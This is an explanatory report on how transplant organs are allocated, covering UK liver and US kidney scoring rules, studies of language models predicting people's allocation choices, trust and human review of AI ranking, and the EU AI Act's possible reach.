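Before training, the language models were barely better than chance at predicting which of two patients people would choose. After training, they predicted most answers correctly, and drinking and dependants affected their predictions much more as they affected people's choices. But for a fixed list of patient features, a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that a computer learns from the data, did about as well as the best language model. People can also read a decision tree to see how it reaches its predictions.

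Fine-tuning also led the models to flip coins, which none had done before, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A model like this could show the right overall level of doubt but too little in the cases that trouble people most. Giving a model a few of one person's answers as examples, without further training, did not recover that person's preferences either.

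### Newer models and the opposite problem

In August 2026, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce), by several of the same researchers, reported a test of 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in all. In their scenario, a kidney could go to a patient with no harmful habits or to one who had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs before stopping. The model could choose either patient or decide at random.

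In an earlier study, people who answered the same question gave the kidney to the first patient 67.6% of the time and to the second 3.2%, and otherwise left it to chance. Most of the models left it to chance nearly every time. Versions with extended reasoning chose the first patient in 9.4% of answers, compared with 24.7% for versions without it.

The models rated patients about as responsible for their own habits as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42. But they rated it more unfair to decide based on the habit, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. The models usually wrote that the patient was responsible and then cited equal treatment as grounds for a random choice, though such text does not necessarily reveal what produced the answer.

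Whether the other patient had known the risks also affected the models' choices much more than people's. Without extended reasoning, the models chose the first patient 37.4% of the time when the other had known the risks, and 12.6% of the time when the other had no easy way to find out. People's judgments hardly changed between the two cases.

This seems to contradict the finding that language models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the wording was responsible, but the models still chose the random option when it was worded as "flip a coin". They attribute the contrast to their scenario, in which the patients were otherwise identical and the habit made no medical difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the earlier pairs also differed only in drinking, and the older models still picked the lighter drinker. Stating that the habit made no medical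 difference may matter, since drinking could otherwise serve as a sign of how long the kidney would last. The studies also tested different models, and neither study separates the effect of the models from the effect of that medical assumption.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) also found a leaning towards equal treatment. All 11 models tested put justice ahead of the other main principles of medical ethics, and they most often took justice to mean equal shares rather than more for those in greater need. Some ethicists would welcome this, and Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the human answers are right. But a health service that wanted to defer to its public could not assume that a newer or more capable model would reproduce its judgments. Extended reasoning brought most models closer to people's ratings of responsibility but, if anything, further from their choices.

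Models can also fail to reflect disagreement among doctors. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The cases covered many kinds of care, including organ transplants. In 24 of them, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet when asked each question ten times, a model typically gave the same answer at least nine times in about four-fifths of the cases. Its answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others.

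Most of the models had overall priorities within the range found among the physicians. But a hospital system that relied on one model would apply the same priorities to all its patients, whereas patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities.

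## Who is harmed when the rule is wrong or out of date?

When a national rule misjudges a patient, it does so at every offer, whereas a patient misjudged by one doctor may do better with the next. Suppose doctors decide independently, and each wrongly passes over a given patient one time in five. The chance of five wrong refusals in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If a single rule also misjudges one patient in five, but always because of a fixed fact about them, such as their age, that fifth of patients is wrongly passed over every time. The error rate is the same, but under the rule all the errors fall on the same people.

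Doctors train together and share prejudices, so their errors overlap too. A rule leaves records, and once someone finds an error in it, one change can correct it for everyone.

Harm from a wrong or outdated rule is hard to find, partly because nobody tells patients that they came second for a liver. Overall totals can miss it too, since the number of transplants stays the same whoever comes first, and total deaths can fall while one group's chances get worse. Each offer also affects the next, because patients whom the rule undervalues stay on the list, get sicker, and compete again with new arrivals whom the rule prefers. They slowly move up if waiting earns points, as it does for kidneys in Britain, but otherwise they can keep losing.

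Under Britain's old rule for allocating donor hearts, children ranked behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would often go to the top of the list from the following week. It expects this to increase children's heart transplants by a third. Doctors, families and members of parliament had pressed for the change.

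### Three faults that produce the same wrong offer

An allocation rule can make wrong predictions or use wrong value weights, and weights that were right when a committee adopted them can become outdated. The results of these errors can look similar, as in the earlier example of two kidney patients. Patient A would live 20 years with the kidney and has waited 2 years. Patient B would live 10 years with it and has waited 6. The rule gives 1 point per predicted year of life and 3 per year waited, so B wins by 28 to 26.

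| Fault | What is actually the case | Correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | B would live only 7 years with the kidney | A 26, B 25 |
| Wrong value weight | Stakeholders always thought a year of waiting was worth 2 points | A 24, B 22 |
| Weight no longer endorsed | Stakeholders used to say 3 points and now say 2 | A 24, B 22 |

In all three cases, B gets a kidney that should have gone to A, and A cannot tell which fault caused the error.

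The faults are discovered in different ways. Hospital records will eventually show that patients like B die sooner than predicted, but they can't show that a year of waiting earns too many points. To find the third fault, someone has to ask the stakeholders again, and until then the rule will look as sound as it did when they approved it.

The American liver score, known as MELD, understated how ill women were. It estimates how soon a patient will die without a transplant, partly from the level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood. Women have lower creatinine on average because they have less muscle. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* describes a 2023 version that remedies this by giving women 1.33 extra points. Early studies suggest that the new version prevents at least 20 deaths a year on the waiting list. The same review notes that earlier versions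 also became less accurate over time because the causes of liver failure were changing.

### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme is the best-documented case of a prediction-based rule that helped patients overall and may have harmed some of them. Before it began on 20 March 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The scheme replaced many of those local choices with a national ranking. The waiting list is fairly short, with 584 adults active at the end of March 2025, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026).

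The ranking covers livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria. Very urgent patients and a few other groups come first. Most of the remaining adults then compete on the Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines in effect as

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

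The software calculates each patient's score anew for every liver, using 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. A patient expected to live 1,600 days with the liver scores 1,300 if they are expected to live 300 days without it, and 700 if they are expected to live 900. Because the software calculates scores to five decimal places, ties almost never occur, and a tiny difference between two uncertain predictions can decide who gets the offer.

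Some patients have conditions that make life miserable without shortening it much, and a score based on survival would put them at a disadvantage. The designers therefore set aside a share of livers for this group. For each liver that reaches this stage, the software makes a random draw, with a 10% chance of offering it to these patients in order of waiting time. Waiting time does not affect the order of patients ranked by benefit.

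NHSBT set up a working unit of experts in November 2013 and asked it to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. A year later, the unit recommended benefit as the goal. The instructions therefore contained the main value judgment before anyone had built a model. Patient groups discussed the principles at annual meetings, but nobody derived the weights from a survey of patients or the public.

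The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three ways to allocate livers in its guide to the scheme. A rule based on need would put the sickest patients first, even if they might not live long after a transplant. A rule based on utility would favour those likely to live longest after a transplant, and more of the sickest would die waiting. A rule based on benefit is a compromise between the two, and the charity calls benefit the hardest of the three to measure.

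### What happened to deaths, and to younger patients

The scheme's defenders have good evidence that it meets its own aims. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Patients also lived longer after joining the list. The study compared two periods, so other improvements in care could have contributed, but the results match what the designers had predicted from simulations.

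Later results are more mixed. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports yearly figures of between 6% and 12% since the scheme began, so at least one year was slightly worse than under the old system. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of this period, and the percentages are not adjusted for how many livers were available.

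The main complaint concerns age. After 2018, livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Attia and colleagues (2024) took this shift as their starting point and tried to explain it, using records of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit together with synthetic data. They compared two age groups whose liver disease was equally severe on the standard British scale, called UKELD:

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
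|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

(Medians do not subtract exactly.) The older group's score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from the second row, where the model predicts that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list. Many younger patients had to become severely ill before they scored that high. The American and continental European severity scores showed no such difference between the age groups.

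The third row looks odd because a 35-year-old should outlive a 65-year-old by decades. But the score covers only five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, points out that the score's designers lacked longer-term data. Most recipients in both age groups survive five years, so the model barely distinguishes between them.

In a hypothetical example, a younger patient would live 25 years with a new liver and an older one would live 12. The table gives their predicted survival without a transplant.

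| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, counting five years at most | 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 years | 5 − 0.7 = 4.3 years |
| Benefit, counting all years | 25 − 2.4 = 22.6 years | 12 − 0.7 = 11.3 years |

The older patient ranks higher in the first comparison and the younger patient in the second. The five-year limit began as a gap in the data, but it works as a value judgment because it gives no weight to any year of life after the fifth. It seems unlikely that anyone would have chosen that weighting on moral grounds.

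### Does the shift towards older patients count as harm?

The scheme's defenders can reply that older patients used to fare worse. Death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups once the scheme began. If a 65-year-old really is likely to die within nine months and a 35-year-old can survive for more than two years, offering the liver to the 65-year-old may save one life without losing the other. Patients with the same UKELD score for liver disease may also not be in equal danger, since the score leaves out age and an older body may tolerate the same disease less well.

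This is a reasonable defence of giving age some weight, but it depends on the prediction that older patients would die more than three times as fast. That prediction is hard to check because patients who seem close to death tend to get a transplant or leave the list, so there are few records of how long they would have lived without one. Attia and colleagues warn that this bias and the short follow-up may make the predicted benefits inaccurate.

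The defence also doesn't cover what happens to people who survive the wait. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a chronic bile duct disease, typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, and one of the leading reasons for a liver transplant in Britain. One patient, who had the operation at 39, told the charities about waiting over three years and becoming too ill to work: "I wasn't living; I was existing." Others described constant itching, repeated infections or thoughts of suicide. These accounts were chosen by the charities, so they can't show how common such experiences are. They do show a kind of harm that the scheme's main measures leave out, because a patient who is seriously ill for three years and then receives a liver counts as a success in statistics about deaths.

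The patient groups accept that fewer people have died waiting. They want quality of life included in the score, a review of how the score uses age, and a published explanation that patients can follow. Their case is strongest on the five-year limit, where the rule fails by its designers' own standard of maximising survival. On quality of life they are asking for a different goal, and someone who cares mainly about preventing deaths could refuse without contradicting themselves.

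The part of the system that stayed local gives some support to the worry about uniform rules. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to individual centres, which choose the recipient. *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to the official review, calls this route a lifeline because doctors can use it to help patients whom the national score disadvantages. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, so some patients whom the rule ranks low may be getting a transplant sooner by accepting a riskier organ.

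### How quickly the liver scheme was repaired

The scheme has had several repairs, and the simplest faults were fixed fastest. One was a software error that involved no fault in the predictions or the values. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver software, which altered how many patients appeared in the rankings. NHSBT removed the change eight days later.

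Updating the predictions took much longer. When statisticians re-estimated the score from newer data, they got what NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) calls "unexpected results". They traced the problem to the registration year chosen as the model's baseline, and the liver advisory group agreed to use the most recent period, 2013–2016, instead of the earliest. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. In May 2023, after discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee, NHSBT overrode the model by setting one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero for patients without cancer, even though that factor was statistically significant.

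None of this changed the goal or the five-year limit. A full review began only in 2025 and surveyed patients and families about their experience of the scheme. Its draft report in September recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and an appeals process. It also recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable. A score based on need would change the scheme's values, and better data alone could not have settled whether to adopt it. According to PSC Support, the draft acknowledged that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not reached the software.

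Those adjustments may be the most worrying part, because the old version still applied to patients even after people had found a fault and agreed on a correction.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were still working out in November 2025 what effect the recommendations would have. The next month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a critic of the score and one of Attia's co-authors, now has a leading part in replacing it.

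### A formula that made Black patients wait longer

In the United States, a formula for kidney function delayed when many Black patients could start accruing waiting time for a transplant. Laboratories use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For years the usual formulas also included race. One widely used version multiplied the result by 1.159 for every Black patient, because Black participants in the studies behind it had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function.

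An adult can start accruing time on the US kidney list when the estimate falls to 20 millilitres per minute, or when dialysis begins. If a Black patient's estimate is exactly 20 without the multiplier, it is 23.2 with it, and the patient can't start accruing time yet. The unadjusted estimate has to fall to about 17.3 before the adjusted one reaches 20, which takes about 11 months if the patient's kidneys lose 3 millilitres per minute each year and about 22 months if they lose 1.5. Patients who decline slowly, and so might have had time to get a transplant before they needed dialysis, lose the most time.

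In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. The OPTN banned race-based estimates for listing in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to look for Black patients whose waiting time should have started earlier and to apply for a correction. By March 2024, more than 14,000 people had received a correction, which added about two years of waiting time on average.

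The fault was mainly in a prediction, or more exactly in a measurement. But whether a medical formula may treat people differently by race is also a moral question, and the profession changed its answer. To that extent the case resembles the third fault, in which people stop endorsing something they once accepted. The remedy here was to remove race from the formula, whereas adding sex to the American liver score reduced an injustice to women. Removing group labels therefore doesn't always make a formula fairer.

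### What a correction can give back

The kidney correction worked as well as it did because waiting time is a recorded number that can be changed later. A hospital could find an old blood test, recalculate the result and set an earlier start date, and a patient who gained two years of waiting time this way moved up the list at once.

The correction could not give patients back the two years. Some had already started dialysis that an earlier transplant might have spared them, and others had died. A new start date also did not help anyone who had never reached a transplant hospital or who had no blood test on record from the right period. The correction did not increase the supply of kidneys, so when one patient moves up, others move down. That seems fair, since their better position came partly from the error, but it means that a late correction disadvantages some people who did nothing wrong.

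The liver scheme can't offer even this much, because waiting time doesn't count towards the benefit score. A young patient whom the old score ranked too low would get a better position at the next offer, but no credit for offers already lost.

Outdated weights are harder to correct retroactively than the race multiplier was. The multiplier distorted estimates of kidney function for as long as laboratories used it, so it made sense to correct a patient's record back to the first qualifying test. But suppose the public favoured a strong priority for younger patients in 2020 and had abandoned it by 2026. An older patient who missed out on a kidney in 2020 did so under values that people held at the time. One who missed out in 2025 may have a complaint, but only if opinion had already changed. Without surveys from the years in between, nobody can tell which patients missed out because the weights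 were out of date.

### Neither case involved values learned from a survey

Experts chose the goal of the liver scheme, and statisticians estimated its predictions from patient records. The kidney formula came from laboratory measurements. Because neither the liver score nor the kidney formula took its weights from a survey of moral preferences, neither case is evidence that surveyed values go out of date, or that using them would have done more or less harm than the experts' choices.

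The liver case shows that a single national rule can move organs from one group to another without anyone having clearly decided that it should. A survey might not have prevented this. If researchers had asked the public in 2014 to choose between need, utility and benefit, many people might well have picked benefit, which sounds like a fair compromise. They would have had no reason to think about a five-year limit in the survival model. A rule can follow people's stated values and still produce results they would reject, because its designers have to settle details that respondents never see.

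Both cases also depended on evidence that outdated values would not produce. Researchers could compare liver scores by age, and anyone could recalculate kidney function without the multiplier. But when values change, deaths and survival may stay as predicted, so the first sign of a problem would probably be complaints from the people who lose. Some groups are much better placed to complain than others. Patients with PSC have a charity, and children who need hearts have doctors and parents to speak for them. Former heavy drinkers, whom Freedman's respondents ranked very low, would probably have fewer allies.

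No one appears to have documented a case of patients being harmed because an allocation system kept using surveyed values that people had since abandoned. This is only slightly reassuring, because such harm has had so little chance to occur. The survey-based prototypes have never allocated an organ, and the nearest working example, the American lung score, follows its survey only loosely. If the community's priorities have changed since that survey, the OPTN has no way of knowing which patients the old ones are harming.

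## What would justify trust in such a system?

If the community's priorities have changed since the 2020 lung survey, patients who trust the lung score to reflect those priorities are mistaken. Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of whatever is trusted, and either can exist without the other. A health service could gain or lose patients' trust depending on how well its leaflet explains a rule, whether or not the rule is a good one.

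### Trusting a system to do what?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in terms of a commitment, which it calls a contract. A person trusts a system if they believe it can keep a particular contract and accept being vulnerable to its decisions. The system is trustworthy under that contract if it can keep it. The person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

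A person's trust in a system is warranted if they would trust it less once it became worse at keeping the contract. A patient's trust in kidney allocation is unwarranted if it rests on how professional the website looks, because the website would look the same whatever the weights were. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which a tool's interface raised doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

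They insist that anyone who discusses trust should state the contract, and allocation is a good example of why. The contract could be that the kidney goes to the patient with the most points, or that it goes to the patient favoured by the values people hold now. A rule with outdated weights fulfils the first contract at every offer but can break the second.

Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. It requires that the user understand how the system actually reaches its decisions, and that this reasoning match what the user already thinks good reasoning looks like. A simple rule is therefore not enough, because someone with no idea how a decision ought to be made can follow every step of a small decision tree and still have no grounds for intrinsic trust.

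In the earlier example, the rule gives three points for each year of waiting, though most stakeholders have come to prefer two. A patient who shares the newer view can read and fully understand the rule. The first condition is met but the second isn't, and a clearer explanation will only make the mismatch more obvious. Jacovi and colleagues would count the resulting distrust as a good outcome, since the system can't keep the contract. Another patient, who knows only that officials once consulted the public, may go on trusting the rule. That trust is unwarranted because it doesn't depend on whether the weights still match anyone's values.

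Extrinsic trust comes from a system's record, as when people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It requires a trustworthy test as well as a trustworthy system. Among other things, the test must measure what the contract promises, and conditions must not have shifted much since it was run. Neither good survival figures nor a comparison with the original survey can establish that the value weights are right. If engineers check a rule from 2020 against answers from 2020, they will get the same result every year, even if people's values have changed since then.

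This account has two limits in organ allocation. The first is that people disagree about how much waiting should count, so no set of weights can match everyone's idea of good reasoning. Someone who dislikes the weights can still trust a different contract, in which a fair procedure chose them, the software applies them to everyone, and somebody will revise them when opinion changes. That is probably the most a national system can promise all its patients, and it can't keep the promise of revision if it relies on a single snapshot of opinion. The second limit is that a rule can match people's reasoning and still be unjust, since a prejudiced person would accept a prejudiced rule.

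Patients also have little choice about being vulnerable. A patient who distrusts the national kidney list usually has no other source of deceased donors' kidneys, so staying on the list is not evidence of trust. Donors and their families can refuse, which makes their trust easier to observe and to lose.

### What people think of AI in allocation

Of the 20 members of the public whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation and 17 urged caution, mostly calling for significant human oversight, so at least 10 held both views. Several wanted AI to do limited jobs, such as filtering patients by criteria people had already set or carrying out a strategy experts had chosen.

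Others hoped that AI would be more impartial than they were. Some worried, for example, that being parents made them favour patients with children. One participant liked the idea of leaving the "cold math" to a computer and not having to feel guilty about the result, but only if people had programmed the computer to weigh the criteria fairly. The relief from guilt is justified only while that condition holds, so someone has to keep checking that it does.

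Participants feared errors, bias against marginalised groups and the loss of a human element. One said the scariest outcome would be a system with no empathy that no longer saw value in a person's life, though some people were attracted by this detachment. Another participant objected that AI systems "don't think like me" and might set different priorities, which is close to the second condition for intrinsic trust.

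Twenty interviews can show people's reasons but not how common those reasons are. The interviewers also told participants at the start that the study was about whether and how AI could help, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

There is little evidence from larger samples. Most participants in the British pilot survey described earlier, *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, found AI acceptable in liver allocation. Jacovi and colleagues would probably not call this trust, because they hold that trust requires the person to face some risk, and most lay people who answer such a survey are not waiting for a liver.

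The American Society of Transplant Surgeons' *General population survey results* describes a much larger survey, on transplantation more generally, of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults in August 2025. Respondents deeply trusted transplant professionals and strongly wanted transparency, but there were major gaps in their familiarity with how allocation works. The society represents some of the professionals it asked about. People can't have intrinsic trust in a rule they don't know, so their trust is at best extrinsic, resting on the belief that experts have checked the system, and it may not transfer to software.

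Better evidence from patients may be coming. In April 2026 the Paris Translational Research Center for Organ Transplantation began *Perceptions of Kidney Transplant Recipients Regarding the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,000 kidney recipients in France and the United States. It asks about AI in medicine and about a system that predicts the loss of a transplanted kidney, but not about who should get a kidney. Because it includes only recipients, it also leaves out the people with the most reason to distrust allocation.

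### Publishing the weights and their date

The simplest safeguard is to publish the weights, as Britain does for kidneys. Anyone can then compare the weights with their own values, as intrinsic trust requires. But most people can't interpret a weight by itself. The recent change to the American lung score, for example, affected some patients far more than people would expect from the headline weight on nearness. Patient groups have asked for a clearer explanation of the British liver score too. It would help to publish trade-offs in ordinary terms, such as how many predicted years of life can outweigh one year of waiting.

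The date and origin of the weights matter just as much. Jacovi and colleagues list several formats that developers already use to document AI systems, including datasheets, which describe datasets. A datasheet for an allocation rule could record who answered the survey, when, and what the designers decided without asking them. If the OPTN ever uses its 2022 kidney answers, a reader in 2030 could see from the datasheet how old they are and how few of them came from patients.

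Publishing the weights has a drawback when hospitals can influence the facts that earn points, because hospitals can see from them what would help their patients most. Publication also doesn't correct problems by itself, since someone outside the system has to notice them and someone inside needs the power and time to fix them.

### Explaining a single decision

A points rule makes it fairly easy to explain why one patient came ahead of another. In the running example, Patient A lost to Patient B by 26 points to 28, with three points for each year of waiting. The hospital could accurately tell A that waiting just over eight months longer would have been enough, and A could check this.

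Patient A could reasonably ask why a year of waiting is worth three points. A fuller explanation would add that A would have come first if a year of waiting had been worth less than 2.5 points. A would then know that the decision depended on a disputed value rather than an obvious medical difference. If stakeholders now prefer two points, A would have grounds to challenge the rule, but would not know this from the shorter explanation.

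Explanations of this kind also have to protect other patients' privacy. The hospital can't fully explain why A wasn't chosen without describing B, and in a small group of urgent patients A might work out who B is. The hospital can avoid this by telling A B's score but not the facts behind it.

An explanation of the ranking also leaves out any kidneys that a surgeon declined on the patient's behalf. Even a perfect account of the points would mislead a patient who had reached the top of the list several times and whose hospital had turned the kidneys down. Husain and colleagues (2025) surveyed American patients, kidney professionals and directors of transplant programmes about whether to tell people on the list about such refusals.

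Professionals and patients may disagree about how open the process should be. *Engaging patients in organ transplant listing meetings* (2025) found contrasting views on whether patients should take part in the meetings where a hospital decides whom to list for a transplant. That decision comes before any ranking, and explaining the software's output doesn't make it more open.

### Passing contested cases to people

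Language models are poor at recognising when people would be torn, but a points rule can do it with arithmetic. Suppose most survey respondents thought a year of waiting was worth between two and three predicted years of life. The order of A and B reverses at 2.5 years, which is within that range, so the software would flag their case. If B had waited only two years longer than A instead of four, A would come first throughout the range, and the software could make the offer without asking anyone.

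This, like a panel vote to overrule the software, would work better for the British kidney exchange than for deceased donors' kidneys, which have to be allocated too quickly for a meeting. Many cases could also be flagged, since the patients at the top of a long list often have similar scores. A committee could decide in advance how to settle them, perhaps by lottery or waiting time. That would keep the process fast and at least make the treatment of disputed cases a deliberate choice.

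The software flags a case because members of the public disagreed with each other about it, so the panel that receives the case knows the public's answer no better than the software does and will have to rely on its own values. The recorded range of opinion can also become outdated. If nearly everyone accepted a penalty for obesity in 2020 and half the public rejects it in 2026, software still using the 2020 answers would treat such a case as settled and never flag it.

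### Appeals

Since 2011, Britain has had a National Appeals Panel for liver patients who do not meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the one bringing the appeal, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. In super-urgent cases, the centres must answer within 12 hours.

Centres brought 149 appeals from 2011 to 2020, and the panel approved 128. Ninety-five of the adults it approved had a transplant, and 90% of them survived for five years, compared with about 83% nationally for routine first transplants. So doctors could identify people who did very well but whom the standard criteria would have excluded. This doesn't mean that the criteria were generally wrong, because the panel looked for patients with good prospects.

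An appeal of this kind gets a patient onto the list but gives them no extra priority. A doctor has to bring it, and there are only about 15 a year, so it is a remedy for unusual patients. Someone whose only complaint is that the rule gives too little weight to waiting is not unusual, because thousands of others could make the same complaint. A successful appeal over ranking would also move another patient down, and that patient would probably never know there had been anything to contest.

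Appeals may be more useful as evidence about the rule. If many doctors appeal for the same reason, the committee has grounds to change the rule for all patients, including those whose doctors did not appeal. This requires someone to record the reasons for every appeal, including those that failed, and review them together.

### A human making the final decision

Six of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed said specifically that a human should make the final decision. Surgeons can already refuse a kidney for their own patient, but a doctor who could reorder the whole list would have much more power.

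Critics object that a human who nearly always accepts the ranking adds little. Reviewers are busy, they usually see the same data as the software, and they may have to justify departing from the ranking but not following it. The relief from guilt that one interviewee hoped for could make this worse, because someone who uses the ranking to avoid feeling responsible has a reason not to examine it. The public might then trust the system because a doctor signs off on each decision, even though the signature makes no difference to the outcome.

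One reply is that a reviewer who rarely disagrees with a rule may still be useful, because a good rule should seldom need correcting. Suppose a rule puts the wrong patient first in five cases out of 100, and the reviewer changes two rankings. The number of errors falls to three if both changes are right and rises to seven if both are wrong. The reviewer changes 2% of rankings in either case, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the review is worth having.

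A better test would adapt Jacovi and colleagues' proposed method for measuring warranted trust, which is to measure how much people trust a system, deliberately make the system better or worse, and measure again. Using practice cases, a hospital could give reviewers some rankings from the normal software and some from a version with planted errors, such as a wrong blood group or a missing year of waiting. Reviewers who accepted both versions equally often would not be a safeguard. The hospital could also have reviewers write down their own choice before seeing the ranking, though this would take longer and would be hard to do in the middle of the night.

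Even a careful reviewer is much better at catching wrong facts than wrong values. A doctor may know that a patient has developed an infection since the last update, and should then be able to overrule the software's ranking. But a doctor who overrules it because waiting time seems to count for too much is replacing the public's values with their own for that one patient. A doctor who thinks the weight is wrong should report it to the people who can change it for everyone. The strongest reason to keep a human in charge is therefore that someone can correct the facts, answer for the decision and halt the system when something has clearly gone wrong.

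### What EU law will require

The European Commission also considers more than a human's formal role. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss AI that employers use to make decisions about workers, including cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. Similarly, in the Commission's examples for public services in *Essential Services*, a system that gives a preliminary assessment of applications for healthcare counts as high-risk even if a case handler decides whether to send an application for further examination.

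"High-risk" is a legal category in the EU's AI Act. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the duties for such systems include independent conformity assessments, risk management and registration. Two of the qualifying uses listed in Annex III of the Act are close to organ allocation. One covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or that grant or withdraw those benefits and services. The other covers emergency services and includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

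Emergency triage is therefore clearly within the Act. The Commission's examples include AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. It is less clear whether the Act covers organ allocation. The best argument that it does comes from another of the Commission's examples, a system that distributes limited hours of home care among people who are already eligible. Patients on a kidney waiting list are in much the same position, because they have all qualified for a transplant and the ranking decides who receives one.

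Such a system might still not count as high-risk. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, contrasts the broad idea of essential services in the Act's preamble with the narrower provisions that trigger high-risk status. Most organ offers are also not emergencies in the usual sense. But a scheme with a tier for patients who may die within days looks more like emergency triage, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as making a whole system high-risk if one module has a listed use. A points rule written entirely by a committee may fall outside the Act, because software that only carries out rules set by people may not count as AI under it. That argument would be weaker for a rule that learned its weights from survey answers.

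The Act probably covers a learned system that ranks patients for organs on behalf of a public authority, but nobody can be sure yet. The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. AI in some medical products can also qualify as high-risk separately, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product.

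These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties for the uses in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They were delayed partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers are supposed to follow.

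Annex III classifies systems by purpose. An allocation system would be in the same category whether its weights came from a survey done last year or ten years ago, so high-risk status would not in itself show that anyone still endorsed the weights. The expiry date on the American emergency lung weights is closer to a compulsory review, although the OPTN's board can make them permanent without repeating the survey.

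## When and how should values be elicited again?

The OPTN has not repeated its surveys, so organ allocation does not yet have an example of a second round. The closest precedent comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Until August 2026, NICE measured how much a treatment improves patients' lives using answers that members of the British public gave in the early 1990s.

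### Three decades on one survey

The EQ-5D is a short questionnaire on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Analysts convert the ratings into a single number with a *value set*, a formula that scores full health as 1 and being dead as 0. The formula comes from interviews in which members of the public say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a particular state of ill health, a method called time trade-off. Someone who thinks ten years in that state are worth the same as eight in full health gives it a value of 0.8. NICE multiplies these values by length of life to get quality-adjusted life years, then works out how much a new treatment costs per extra quality-adjusted life year.

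The first British value set was based on data from 3,395 people (Jonker, *The impact of demographic change on value set validity and obsolescence*, 2024). The fieldwork took place in 1993 (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, 2026). NICE has preferred the EQ-5D to other questionnaires since 2008. Its guidance recommended the old values for more than two decades (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, *EQ-5D population norms for England*, 2026).

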